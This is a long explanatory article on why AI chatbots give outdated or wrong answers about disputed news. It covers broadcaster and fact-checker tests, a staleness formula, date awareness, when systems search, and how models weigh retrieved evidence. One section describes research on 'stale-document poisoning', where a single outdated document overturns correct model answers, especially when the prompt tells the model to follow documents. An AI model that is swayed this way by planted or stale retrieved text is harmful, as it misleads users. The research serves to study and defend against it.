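The Maduro denials came within hours of the event. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a much larger study of AI assistants. In that study, outdated answers persisted for weeks or months after a change, and the assistant had often cited a source.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a test by 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. In late May and early June 2025, they put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. The study lists outdated information among the most common accuracy errors but gives no separate figure for it, so its share of that 20% is unknown.

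| Assistant | Subject | Answer | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot | The current pope | Francis | Francis had died in April; Leo XIV was pope |
| ChatGPT | Germany's chancellor and NATO's secretary general | Olaf Scholz and Jens Stoltenberg | Both had left office |
| Copilot | Winner of Portugal's legislative elections | The 2024 result | Portugal had voted again in May 2025 |
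| ChatGPT, Gemini | Trump's second term | A possibility | Trump was already in office |
| Copilot | Bird flu | A vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" | The BBC article it cited was from 2006 |

None of these facts was in dispute, but the errors matter for disputed news because they show that finding a source does not guarantee a current answer. In the bird flu case the source was old, while in others it was up to date and the assistant misrepresented it. Gemini, for example, treated Trump's re-election as still to come while citing a White House page that contained the correct information. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same reply. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combine articles from different dates into one misleading account. If a claim had moved from "alleged" to "confirmed", an assistant could therefore report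 a mayor's guilty plea in one sentence and say in the next that the mayor denies the allegation.

The study's design may have made some of these errors more likely, because each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which could have led it away from better pages. When Yle asked about the pope, ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia article about Yle itself.

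Answers about fast-moving stories had problems most often. Leaving aside problems with sourcing, the journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. Speed of change explains only part of the difference, because the trade-war question also requires interpretation, unlike the World Cup question.

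Gemini also gave a denial similar to those about Maduro. Yle and the Portuguese broadcaster RTP each asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two astronauts had spent about nine months on the International Space Station, on a mission planned for eight days, because their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini told RTP that this was "a misconception" and suggested that science fiction films or misinformation might have confused the user. It added that no astronauts were currently stranded, which was true by then but did not answer a question about the past. The reply cited no sources, so Gemini may well have relied on memory alone.

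The assistants declined 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full set, or 0.5%, so they answered nearly everything whether or not they had current information. In the BBC's first round, with answers from December 2024, they had declined 3%. They improved in other ways between the two rounds. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem from 31% to 25%.

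These figures describe old systems, since the ChatGPT that the broadcasters tested ran on GPT-4o. The EBU was still citing the study's 45% figure at a United Nations side event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Newer evidence suggests that the problem persists. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and that no model repeated the main falsehoods around the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed that a policy or figure had changed.

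### Full Fact's trial of claims before and after a fact-check

An earlier Full Fact trial mostly found the opposite error, with chatbots confirming false claims. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Google's Gemini just before publishing the fact-check, and again afterwards. For a model with web search, this comes close to testing a change in a claim's status, because the fact-check has just improved the best public evidence on the claim.

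In the first five months, the charity identified 39 major errors, most of them involving images or video. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted an AI-generated picture of a window on a Ryanair flight as real, and ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israel's missile defenses. In a few cases, chatbots dismissed real material as fake. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated.

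Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors cannot be turned into an error rate. The 39 are entries in a published list, 33 from before the fact-checks appeared and six from after, and one entry can cover wrong answers from several models. For example, four models mistook a video of a September 2025 march for one of a May 2026 march, and this is one entry. Five of the six later entries are earlier errors that a model kept making.

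The results after publication were mixed:

- Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself, as did every model that had misread a Green Party campaign video as an election celebration.
- Grok came to reject a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, using Full Fact's article. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called it real.
- Grok continued to accept a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.
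- Grok had invented a remark by Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact-check it dropped the remark but denied that Mamdani was the mayor.

The Mamdani answer looks like a stale verdict, since Mamdani took office only in January 2026, but Full Fact does not give a cause. The trial also does not establish why some models missed the new fact-checks. The models may not have searched, their searches may not have returned the fact-checks, or they may have found the fact-checks but not relied on them.

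OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact had reached the models through an API, which developers use to send questions to a model from their own programs. OpenAI replied that this is not the typical ChatGPT experience, and pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files. The second objection has some force, because a model that cannot open a picture has to judge it from whatever text it can find, but this does not excuse a confident answer that the picture is real.

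Google called the models "out-of-date" and the developer channel unrepresentative. It said that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, they were "consistently debunked". Google ran that check after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so it shows little about how the website would have answered before they appeared. The description "out-of-date" fits Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, but it fits Gemini 3.1 Pro less well, since that model belonged to what Full Fact describes as Google's most recent generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in nine of the 39 entries. X did not respond when Full Fact approached it about Grok.

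### NPR and NewsGuard's test of foreign falsehoods

Consumer chatbots did better in a test that used 15 false stories supplied by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Russia, China or Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread the stories since December 2025. For each story, researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026 NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with internet access. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that on average the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

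NPR, the American public radio network, counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, correctly analyzed the claim or its sources in the body, and reached the right conclusion. NPR classed answers that met only some of these conditions as muddled and counted them as failures.

When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it; pro-Russian sites had spread a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation. The caveat was accurate, but it came so late that a hurried reader would have come away believing the story.

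NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, this time counting a failure only when nothing challenged the false story. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard is lenient to search engines, since a user may click on the one bad link out of ten, but the chatbots still failed less often. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both, though they debunked the stories more often than not. Google's summaries mostly succeeded, Bing's mostly failed and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

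These scores are a poor measure of accuracy about news in general because every story in the test was false. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected the premise, and Gemini traced it to a Russian disinformation campaign. ChatGPT and Perplexity had also rejected the premise of the question about Maduro in January, but that premise was true. A chatbot that treated every shocking claim as misinformation would score very well on NPR's test but fail *Wired*'s.

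The failures in NPR's test probably had more to do with the chatbots' sources than with their training cutoffs, because all the chatbots could search. When Claude failed, its answers cited state-aligned sites more often than when it succeeded. Some researchers suspect that Russia floods the web with propaganda to influence chatbots. *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, 2025) found little evidence of this in a small analysis of chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites. It suggests that such references can appear where credible coverage is missing. Disputed stories often have the same problem in their first hours, when many posts repeat the claim and there is hardly any good reporting on it.

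The companies' replies to NPR resembled those to Full Fact. Google disagreed with the methodology, called the questions "rare", and argued that many of the failed answers still gave useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said that its answers draw on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources.

Some of the companies also changed how their products handle the questions they had failed. Microsoft's search engine no longer generates a summary for the failed queries that NPR shared, and Google told NPR it had updated some of its responses. In 2024, Meta similarly rewrote its assistant's replies about the Trump shooting. These fixes help people who ask the same questions, but they make published failures a poor basis for retesting. If a chatbot now answers the monastery or Maduro question correctly, it may have become better at handling new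 events, or its developer may have fixed that one answer.

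## Deciding whether a remembered verdict may be out of date

A chatbot that can search the web still needs some way of deciding when to do so, and by the Tow Center's account ChatGPT denied the Maduro raid because that decision went wrong. For a disputed claim, the decision depends on how likely it is that the remembered verdict has changed. A developer could break it into four steps:

1. Get today's date from outside the model's memory, for instance from the clock of the computer it runs on.
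2. Work out how much time has passed since the model's knowledge of the subject ends.
3. Judge how often claims of this kind change status.
4. Search if the chance of a change, together with the harm a stale answer would do, outweighs the cost and delay of searching.

Most products combine all four steps into one quick judgement by the model or a routing system, so it can be hard to tell which step failed when an answer is out of date.

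### A simple formula for staleness

Suppose that claims of some kind change status at a steady average rate λ (the Greek letter lambda), counted in changes per year. The chance that a verdict still stands after t years is then

P(unchanged) = exp(−λt)

where exp is the exponential function. If λ is 0.16, or roughly one change every six years, about 85% of verdicts still stand after one year, 73% after two and 45% after five.

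The chance that the claim is true combines the case in which its status has stayed the same with the case in which it has changed:

P(true now) = P(unchanged) × p0 + P(changed) × q

Here p0 is the remembered chance that the claim is true, and q is the chance that it is true given that its status has changed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model remembers an accusation as debunked, with a 5% chance of being true. If a year has passed and λ is 0.16, there is a 15% chance that the status has changed. If 60% of such changes involve claims that are true, the probability that the accusation is true is 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.6, or about 0.13. The accusation is still probably false, but it is more than twice as likely to be true as the original 5%, and about two thirds of the 13% comes from the possibility of a change.

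The answer depends heavily on the inputs. With p0 fixed at 0.05, the chance that the claim is true comes out as follows:

| Chance that the status changed | q = 0.3 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 15% | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

This method has a problem with past events, because whether the mayor took the money doesn't change as time passes. If 5% was a well-calibrated estimate at the knowledge cutoff, it already allowed for later surprises, and another year without news should leave it at 5%. Then q could be at most one third, because 0.15 × 1/3 is already 0.05. The example's inputs therefore imply that 5% was too low to begin with. That is plausible for a verdict of "false" that rested on thin evidence, as *USA Today*'s did in March 2020, but less so for a doctored photo whose original someone has found. The problem doesn't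 arise for facts that do change, such as who holds an office.

The 15% matters more than the 0.13 when a model decides whether to search, because a user who asks about the mayor would want to hear about a guilty plea, a withdrawn accusation or a new inquiry, whether or not it favors the mayor.

The steady rate is also a simplification. Most of the true Twitter rumors that Zubiaga and colleagues followed were resolved within five hours, so their rate of change was very high at first and then dropped. A criminal case can go a year without change and then change completely on the day of the verdict. A remembered trial date that has since passed is a much better reason to search than any average rate.

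The only input that is easy to find is t. Nobody seems to have measured λ for disputed claims, and there is no published revision rate for fact-checkers' ratings. Measuring q would take a large collection of claims that changed status, with a record of how each one changed. Using only famous reversals would bias the estimate, because people remember those claims for having been reversed. Estimates of p0 may also be unreliable, since Qian and colleagues found large errors in both directions in models' reports of what they know. The formula is therefore more useful for showing which inputs matter than for producing a number, and 0.13 is at most a rough guide to how firmly a model should word its answer.

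### Today's date and the time since the cutoff

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) that a language model given no date behaves as if the present were close to the end of its training data. In the formula, that makes both t and the chance of a stale verdict close to zero, so the model has no reason to search.

In one of two tests of the assumed year, the researchers gave models the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and looked at the tense of the next word. A model that continues with "was" treats 1960 as past. The assumed current year is the first year for which present and future forms are more likely than past ones. For 13 base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, this year differed from the year of the training data cutoff by 0.85 years on average.

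In the other test, the researchers asked models for the current year. Base models gave scattered answers. OLMo2, a family of open models, settled on 2023 only after its developer trained it on example conversations, in which 2023 was the most common year. When the researchers added 200 to every year in those conversations and repeated the training, the model answered 2223.

Developers can try to correct the date by writing it into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The researchers tested this with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 on a small OLMo2 model that they had trained with dated system prompts. When asked directly, the model gave the year in the prompt 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time and always implied a year between 2019 and 2030. Among the larger models, Qwen3.5-27B did best, giving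 the right year every time and matching it in tense for 53.3% of the years. Size alone did not solve the problem, since Gemma3-27B gave the right year only 29.6% of the time.

These results probably make the problem look worse than it is in daily use. Most of the 351 years are decades away from the training data, while a chatbot usually has to adjust by a year or two. When the prompt gave 2029, the small model's tenses matched it exactly. The study also did not examine whether verb tense affects factual answers. A model might give the correct date on request and then describe a trial set for last May as upcoming, but nobody has measured how often this happens. In Phan and Nguyen's test of Vietnamese addresses, a date in the question changed what several models recalled, but the newer fact was already in the training data.

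A date is easy to add to the system prompt, and Meta's Llama 3 models already have one there. The prompt should also include the knowledge cutoff, because a model needs both dates to work out how much time has passed. The result will be approximate, since effective cutoffs differ from announced ones. This matters little for slow-changing claims. In the example above, a six-month error would raise the chance of a change from 15% to about 21%, which is unlikely to alter the decision to search.

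### How fast a kind of claim changes

The practice of sorting questions by how fast their answers change goes back to *FreshLLMs* (2023), in which Vu and colleagues introduced a test of 600 questions. The test divides them into questions whose answers almost never change, those whose answers typically change over several years, those whose answers change within a year or less, and those with false premises.

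Later work automated the sorting. For *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025), Pletenev, Marina and colleagues collected 4,757 questions, mostly from users of a chat assistant, and linguists marked each as "evergreen" if its answer stays the same or "mutable" if it changes. A small classifier trained on these labels scored 0.91 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gave 0.64. GPT-4.1 scored 0.81. The classifier made mistakes on questions involving superlatives or living people; for example, it labeled "How many works has Stephen King written?" as evergreen.

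This kind of sorting is a poor fit for disputed news. The answer to "Did the mayor take the money?" never changes, so the question is evergreen under the definition, and a router that relied on such labels might well answer it from memory. But the evidence can change, and the model's memory may already contain clues that it could, such as an open investigation, a pending trial, records withheld by a government, or a verdict of "false" based only on a lack of evidence. A router that checked for these clues would probably do better on disputed claims than one that checks whether the answer can change, but there seems to be no published test of such a router.

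Another approach is to estimate the rate from a claim's own history. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, did this for heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organizations and company owners. They divided the number of times each post had changed hands before a model's cutoff by the number of years on record, then put that rate into the exponential formula above. They judged the resulting scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen fact that has changed scores higher than a randomly chosen one that hasn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every changed fact scores higher than every unchanged one. This method reached 0.709, which is respectable given that it doesn't use the model.

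The method failed for posts with no recorded change before the cutoff, because it gave all of them a rate of zero. These were only 8% of the questions in the study, but most disputed claims have also had just one status since they appeared, and a model needs to anticipate their first change. A usable λ would have to come from similar claims, such as all bribery allegations under police investigation, and nobody has published such rates.

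### Why confidence is a poor trigger

A model can be very sure of something that used to be true, so searching only when it is unsure would miss some outdated answers. The study by Elbadry and colleagues puts Llama 2's cutoff in September 2022, when Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania. Josh Shapiro took over in January 2023, but when the researchers asked Llama 2 who governed the state in 2024, it answered Wolf. The model had learned the old answer well, and its training gave it no reason to be less certain.

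The researchers built a set of 3,511 dated questions about 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database that records when people took up and left their posts. They counted a fact as changed if the answer at the model's cutoff differed from the answer in April 2026. They put the questions to six open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families and tried existing methods for spotting wrong answers:

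- Some of these methods measure how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words, known as entropy, or compare the meanings of several answers to the same question.
- Others look inside the model for signs that a statement is true or that the model is uncertain.

On average across the six models, these methods reached AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56, little better than guessing which facts had changed. A rule that flagged answers with entropy above the 80th percentile missed 55% of those that named a former holder of a post. About 31% of these outdated answers had lower entropy than a typical correct answer. Asking the model several times doesn't help either, because it gives the same outdated name each time.

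The researchers then trained their own detector, a linear probe. A language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers while producing an answer, and a linear probe takes a weighted sum of them to give one score. The researchers adjusted the weights so that the score was high for changed facts and low for unchanged ones, then tested the probe on facts not used in training. It reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model. They used only questions about years after the cutoff, since otherwise the probe could have done well just by detecting recent years. When they included earlier years, the AUROC rose to between 0.94 and 0.98.

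A model can't remember events that happened after its training, so the probe must be detecting something that makes a change likely. That seems to involve more than how often a post changes holders, because on facts with a recorded earlier change the probe scored 0.905 and the history method 0.709. The training text may also contain hints, such as a term about to end or a coach on a losing streak, but Elbadry and colleagues did not establish where the signal comes from. They found it was weaker for facts that large text collections rarely mention alongside a date, with an AUROC of 0.782 for the least mentioned quarter and 0.945 for the most mentioned. A small local scandal would probably resemble the least mentioned facts.

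To see whether the probe would be useful in practice, they simulated a system that can check only 20% of its answers and chooses those with the highest scores:

| Method for choosing what to check | Share of outdated facts found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Probe trained to detect wrong answers | 29% |
| Entropy of the first word | 45% |
| History of past changes | 49% |
| Probe trained to detect changed facts | 63% |

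Confidence is therefore a weak but still useful signal for when to check, since choosing by entropy caught more than twice as many outdated facts as choosing at random. Overall accuracy improved less than the table suggests. With the same 20% budget, 76.5% of answers were correct with the probe, 73.0% with entropy and 71.7% with random choice. All these figures assume that every check returns the right answer, which real searches don't always do.

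The results may not carry over to disputed news. Every fact in the main test had a single correct holder at any given time, which is not true of an allegation that credible sources disagree on. The models were small, with at most nine billion parameters, and none had a cutoff later than June 2024. The probe transferred fairly well to kinds of facts it had not seen in training, with an average AUROC of 0.82, but these were also database entries about posts, titles and ownership. The probe lost most of its advantage over entropy on posts with no earlier change, which are the closest match to a typical disputed claim. It found 48% of the outdated facts in that group, and entropy found 44%.

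Training a probe for disputed claims would require thousands of claims labeled with the dates their status changed, and existing collections of fact-checks mostly lack those dates. It would also require access to the model's internal activations. For a commercial model, only the developer has that access.

A model's confidence is more useful for deciding whether it ever learned a fact. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) asked four commercial models 783 questions about fixed facts from before their cutoffs. With web search turned off, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by only 8 to 14 percentage points on average. With search available, the gap grew to between 17 and 27 points because the models became overconfident. Developers who want to use confidence to trigger a search should therefore measure it before giving the model access to search.

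### How products decide when to search

When Google first offered web search to developers using its Gemini models, in 2024, the system estimated how much a search would help with each question and searched if that score passed a threshold. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the default threshold was 0.7 and that developers could change it. Google said it offered the setting because searching slows down responses.

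Google's current instructions for programmers don't include the threshold, and the model itself judges whether a search can improve the answer. Anthropic also leaves the choice to the model, but publishes more detail. According to its documentation page *Web search tool*, Claude searches for recent events, current prices and details about people or organizations that might have changed. It answers directly when a question draws on stable knowledge, such as "established facts". Developers can use the system prompt to make Claude search more readily.

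A late resolution fits the first list reasonably well, since a bribery case is news about a person. A reopened claim is riskier because, if the training text repeatedly describes it as debunked, the model may well treat that verdict as established fact and skip the search. A developer could reduce this risk by instructing the model in the system prompt to search on any contested news claim, including those it remembers as settled.

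There is some evidence that a model's decision to search depends partly on whether the answer can change. Pletenev and colleagues put 400 of their questions to GPT-4o and recorded when it searched. Whether a question was evergreen or mutable correlated with those decisions at 0.66 to 0.77, depending on whether the labels came from linguists or from the classifier. Measures of uncertainty correlated at 0.36 at most, but GPT-4o's website doesn't show word probabilities, so those measures presumably came from other models, which would put uncertainty at a slight disadvantage in the comparison. If chatbots do decide this way, they are liable not to search for disputed claims about the past, because the answers look fixed.

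On easy cases, models usually search when they should. In August 2026 Kale gave the same four models 288 questions whose answers had changed after their cutoffs, such as who currently runs a certain company:

| Model | Searched | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% |

Between 6% and 12.5% of answers were given without a search, and all of them were wrong, which follows from how Kale chose the questions. These questions were in the present tense and asked about things that obviously change. Models would probably search less often for a question like "Did the mayor take the money?", which lacks both of these clues that a remembered answer may be out of date, but Kale did not test such questions.

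Missed searches were still the smaller problem. Kale also built a simple system that always ran a Google search and gave the model a summary of the top two results. With it, GPT-5 got 90.9% right. If GPT-5 had chosen to search every time, and had correctly answered every question it previously didn't search for, it would have reached only about 79%. Most of the remaining gap must come from what the model searched for, what the search engine returned and how the model used the results.

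### What a search costs

Searching is cheap for a single question. According to Kale, OpenAI and Anthropic both charge programmers $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each. Google charges $14 per 1,000 after the first 5,000 in a month, and counts each search separately if the model runs several for one question. In 2024, Google charged $35 per 1,000 questions answered with search. Anthropic expects a question about a single fact to take one to three searches. Having the model read the results costs extra, because AI companies charge for text by the token, or word fragment. In Anthropic's sample response to a question about when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, the input came to 6,039 tokens.

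If a search costs one cent and there is a 15% chance that a verdict is stale, searching is justified when a stale answer would do more than about seven cents' worth of harm. If the chance is only 1%, the harm has to be more than a dollar. In Kale's test, searches led to a correct answer only about 67% to 78% of the time, which raises both thresholds somewhat. Telling someone that an official's guilt is unproven after the official has pleaded guilty seems to do more harm than either threshold requires, as does repeating an accusation that a court has thrown out. The model should therefore search for nearly any disputed news claim whose status could plausibly have changed.

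Companies have a stronger reason to economize. At these prices, a service that answered a hundred million questions a day would spend a million dollars a day if it searched once for each, though a company with its own search engine presumably pays much less. Cost and delay are good reasons not to search before writing a poem or solving an equation, but they don't justify skipping the search on a disputed news story, since such questions are probably a small share of the total.

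### Questions that sound implausible

An implausible premise is a reason to search. A routing system can also go wrong by treating it as a sign of a bad question, as Perplexity's apparently did with the Maduro question, according to CJR. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 questions about startling events missing from its memory, 30 of which really happened. If it denies all 100, it gives 30 wrong answers. Searching once for each question would cost about a dollar in total and would probably correct most of the 30, while also turning up evidence against many of the other 70.

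A user's question can also be evidence of a change. Few people would ask why the United States captured Maduro unless they had seen a report of it. The question therefore makes a sudden change more likely, even though an estimate based on his more than ten years as president would have put the chance quite low. The report may be false, so a search is still the best way to check.

When a claim has been reopened, a model's memory of the old verdict makes questions about it seem suspicious. A model trained on 2020 coverage of the laboratory-leak claim could easily mistake a sincere question about it for misinformation. A router that gives less effort to questions that seem suspicious would search least for the claims that older coverage dismissed most firmly, including the few that investigators have since reopened.

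## Weighing search results against what the model remembers

The models in Kale's test still gave many wrong answers after searching. When a retrieved page contradicts a model's memory, the model can keep a wrong remembered answer although the page is right, or drop a right one in favor of a page that is false or out of date.

In the example of the mayor accused of taking a contractor's money, a model could rely too much on either its memory or its search results. A model trained before the guilty plea might find a report of the plea and still answer that the allegation is unproven. A newer model that learned of the plea in training might find the original March article and give the same outdated answer. Making a model rely more on search results will probably reduce the first error and increase the second, so a useful test has to measure both.

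### Keeping a wrong answer

*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), which has over 7,000 claims, many from published fact-checks. The researchers first asked each model several times, without any documents, whether a claim was true. They counted the model as confident if its verdict never changed and unsure if it did. The verdict could also be right or wrong, which makes four possible states.

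They then supplied evidence and calculated three figures:

- The correction rate is the share of wrong verdicts that the model corrects after reading accurate evidence.
- The persistence rate is the share of right verdicts that the model keeps after reading false evidence. GPT-4o produced the false evidence by changing names in the real evidence or altering its meaning.
- The margin is the correction rate plus the persistence rate, minus 1.

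A model that ignored every document would have a margin of 0, because it would never change a verdict. A model that followed every document would also have a margin of 0, because it would correct all its wrong verdicts but lose all its right ones. A positive margin means that accurate evidence changes the model's wrong verdicts more often than false evidence changes its right ones, so the model can tell good evidence from bad to some extent. A negative margin means the reverse.

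Another part of PAVE uses 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025, all too recent for the models to have learned. It measures how often models that got a claim wrong corrected themselves after reading accurate evidence.

| Model | Confident errors corrected, older claims | Confident errors corrected, new events | Confident right verdicts kept | Combined margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 47% | 72% | +0.235 |
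| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 29% | 56% | +0.085 |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 24% | 49% | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30% | 91% | 51% | −0.115 |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 28% | 72% | −0.190 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 54% | 40% | −0.521 |
| Llama3-8B | 31% | 95% | 30% | −0.661 |

The combined margin is the sum of the margins for confident and unsure verdicts, so it can range from −2 to 2. For confident verdicts, only DeepSeek-V3 had a clearly positive margin (about 0.12). No model corrected more than 44% of its confident errors on older claims. A model's accuracy without documents also did not reliably predict how it would handle them. Qwen3-32B started with 88% of its verdicts right and DeepSeek-V3 with 64%, but after seeing false evidence, each still had the right verdict on only about 45% of all claims.

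To see what these rates mean for a search system, suppose a model holds 100 confident verdicts, ten of them stale, and a search returns accurate evidence nine times in ten and misleading evidence otherwise. Accurate evidence reaches nine of the ten stale verdicts, and misleading evidence reaches nine of the 90 good ones. At DeepSeek-V3's rates, the model would correct about 3.7 stale verdicts and lose about 2.5 good ones. Llama3-8B would correct 2.8 and lose 6.3, so it would do better without searching. This assumes accurate evidence never spoils a good verdict.

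Five of the seven models corrected confident errors about new events more often than those about older claims, though the difference was negligible for Mistral-7B. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 did the opposite. Sun and colleagues conclude that models generally take in missing information more readily than they revise confident errors. If the same is true of news, a search should help most with an unseen event such as the Maduro raid, because the model has no earlier account to revise. It should help least with a reopened claim, because the model may keep the firm verdict it learned despite the search results.

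The evidence for this is only suggestive. Every new event in the test was true, so a model that agreed with any claim a document supported would have scored 100%. The model had got the older claims wrong, but their status had not necessarily changed. The models are also old or small by today's standards. Within the Llama 3 family, the margin rose with size and reached 0.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version, so current large models probably do better than the table suggests.

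A smaller test in the same study resembles disputed news more closely because "unproven" was one of the possible verdicts. On 3,000 health claims, Phi-4 and Llama3-8B corrected 61% and 74% of their confident errors, but they kept only about 30% of their confident correct verdicts. Llama3-8B thus seems to change its verdicts too rarely on the older claims in the table and too often on health claims, so developers can't assume that a model will behave the same way on different kinds of claims.

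Sun and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no retraining. The system prompts the model for a verdict five times with the evidence and five times without it, and measures how much the model's probability for "true" varies in each case. If the answers vary much more with the evidence, the system discards the evidence and uses the remembered verdict. When half the evidence was accurate and half false, this method got between 57% and 63% of verdicts right, compared with 50% for guessing. It was the best method tested for four of six models. But it is poorly suited to stale verdicts. A model that learned "debunked" from hundreds of articles will give that answer very consistently, and if an accurate report of a reversal makes its answers vary much more, the system will discard the report.

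### Dropping a right answer

An outdated page can mislead a model even if nobody planted or falsified it. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which accepted guidance had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One of the legal reversals came in 2024, when the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies. The researchers asked a model each question first without documents and then with one outdated document. They counted the second answer as poisoned if it was wrong and the first was right.

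On the medical questions, a single neutral line giving a year and the old recommendation overturned 30% of right answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% from Qwen 2.5 7B, both small open models. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. A developer who tells a model in the system prompt to rely on search results gives it a similar instruction.

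Better models can also lose correct answers when given outdated documents. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly without documents, but with one outdated document, it lost 74 of its 83 right answers in medicine and 16 of 79 in the other three fields. The study's standard prompt included an instruction to follow the document, so GPT-5.5 may have been complying with it. The loss would probably have been smaller with a neutral prompt.

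When given current documents instead of outdated ones, the open models corrected 97% to 100% of their errors. That is far above the correction rates in PAVE, most likely because these documents stated the answer in one line and the prompt told the models to follow it. Real evidence on a disputed story is seldom so direct, so the correction rates may not carry over to ordinary search results. The poisoning rates may not either, because a full web page contains more clues to its age than a single line does.

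Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models can tell from dates when a document is no longer valid. For 50 of the reversals, they changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, using one date when the old guidance was still valid and one when it wasn't. They scored each model by how often it gave the old answer while it was valid, minus how often it did so afterwards. A model that always switched at the right time would score 1, and one that ignored the date would score 0.

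| Model | Dates only | Told in a sentence when the guidance lapsed | Told in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only dates, even the large models rarely switched from the old guidance. They switched almost every time once the prompt stated when that guidance stopped applying. A date alone doesn't show whether guidance still applies, since a recommendation from 2015 may still be good today, and a careful reader given only a year would also have to guess. A system should therefore find out when a statement lapsed and tell the model.

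A small model may be misled by a document even when it can identify the document as outdated. In a separate experiment, Llama 3.1 8B classified all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, though it also misclassified 39 of the 87 current ones. When the researchers gave it 53 of the same outdated claims and told it to follow them, it got 35 answers wrong, all on questions it could answer correctly without documents. The classification and the answer came from separate prompts, so the answering prompt did not include the model's classification.

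### Why disputed news is harder

Every reversal in that study has an official source that replaced the old answer. Some disputed claims get something similar, such as a guilty plea or a court ruling, and a search system could pass its date on to the model, but most don't. There is no exact date when "debunked" stopped being a fair description of the laboratory-accident claim, because opinion shifted over months. The date on PolitiFact's editor's note is when PolitiFact withdrew its verdict on the separate engineering claim.

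The old answer may also have no clear replacement. A claim that was "false" last year may now be "in dispute", whereas doctors either still recommend a treatment or they don't. A model that has learned to replace an outdated answer with its opposite would wrongly call the disputed claim true.

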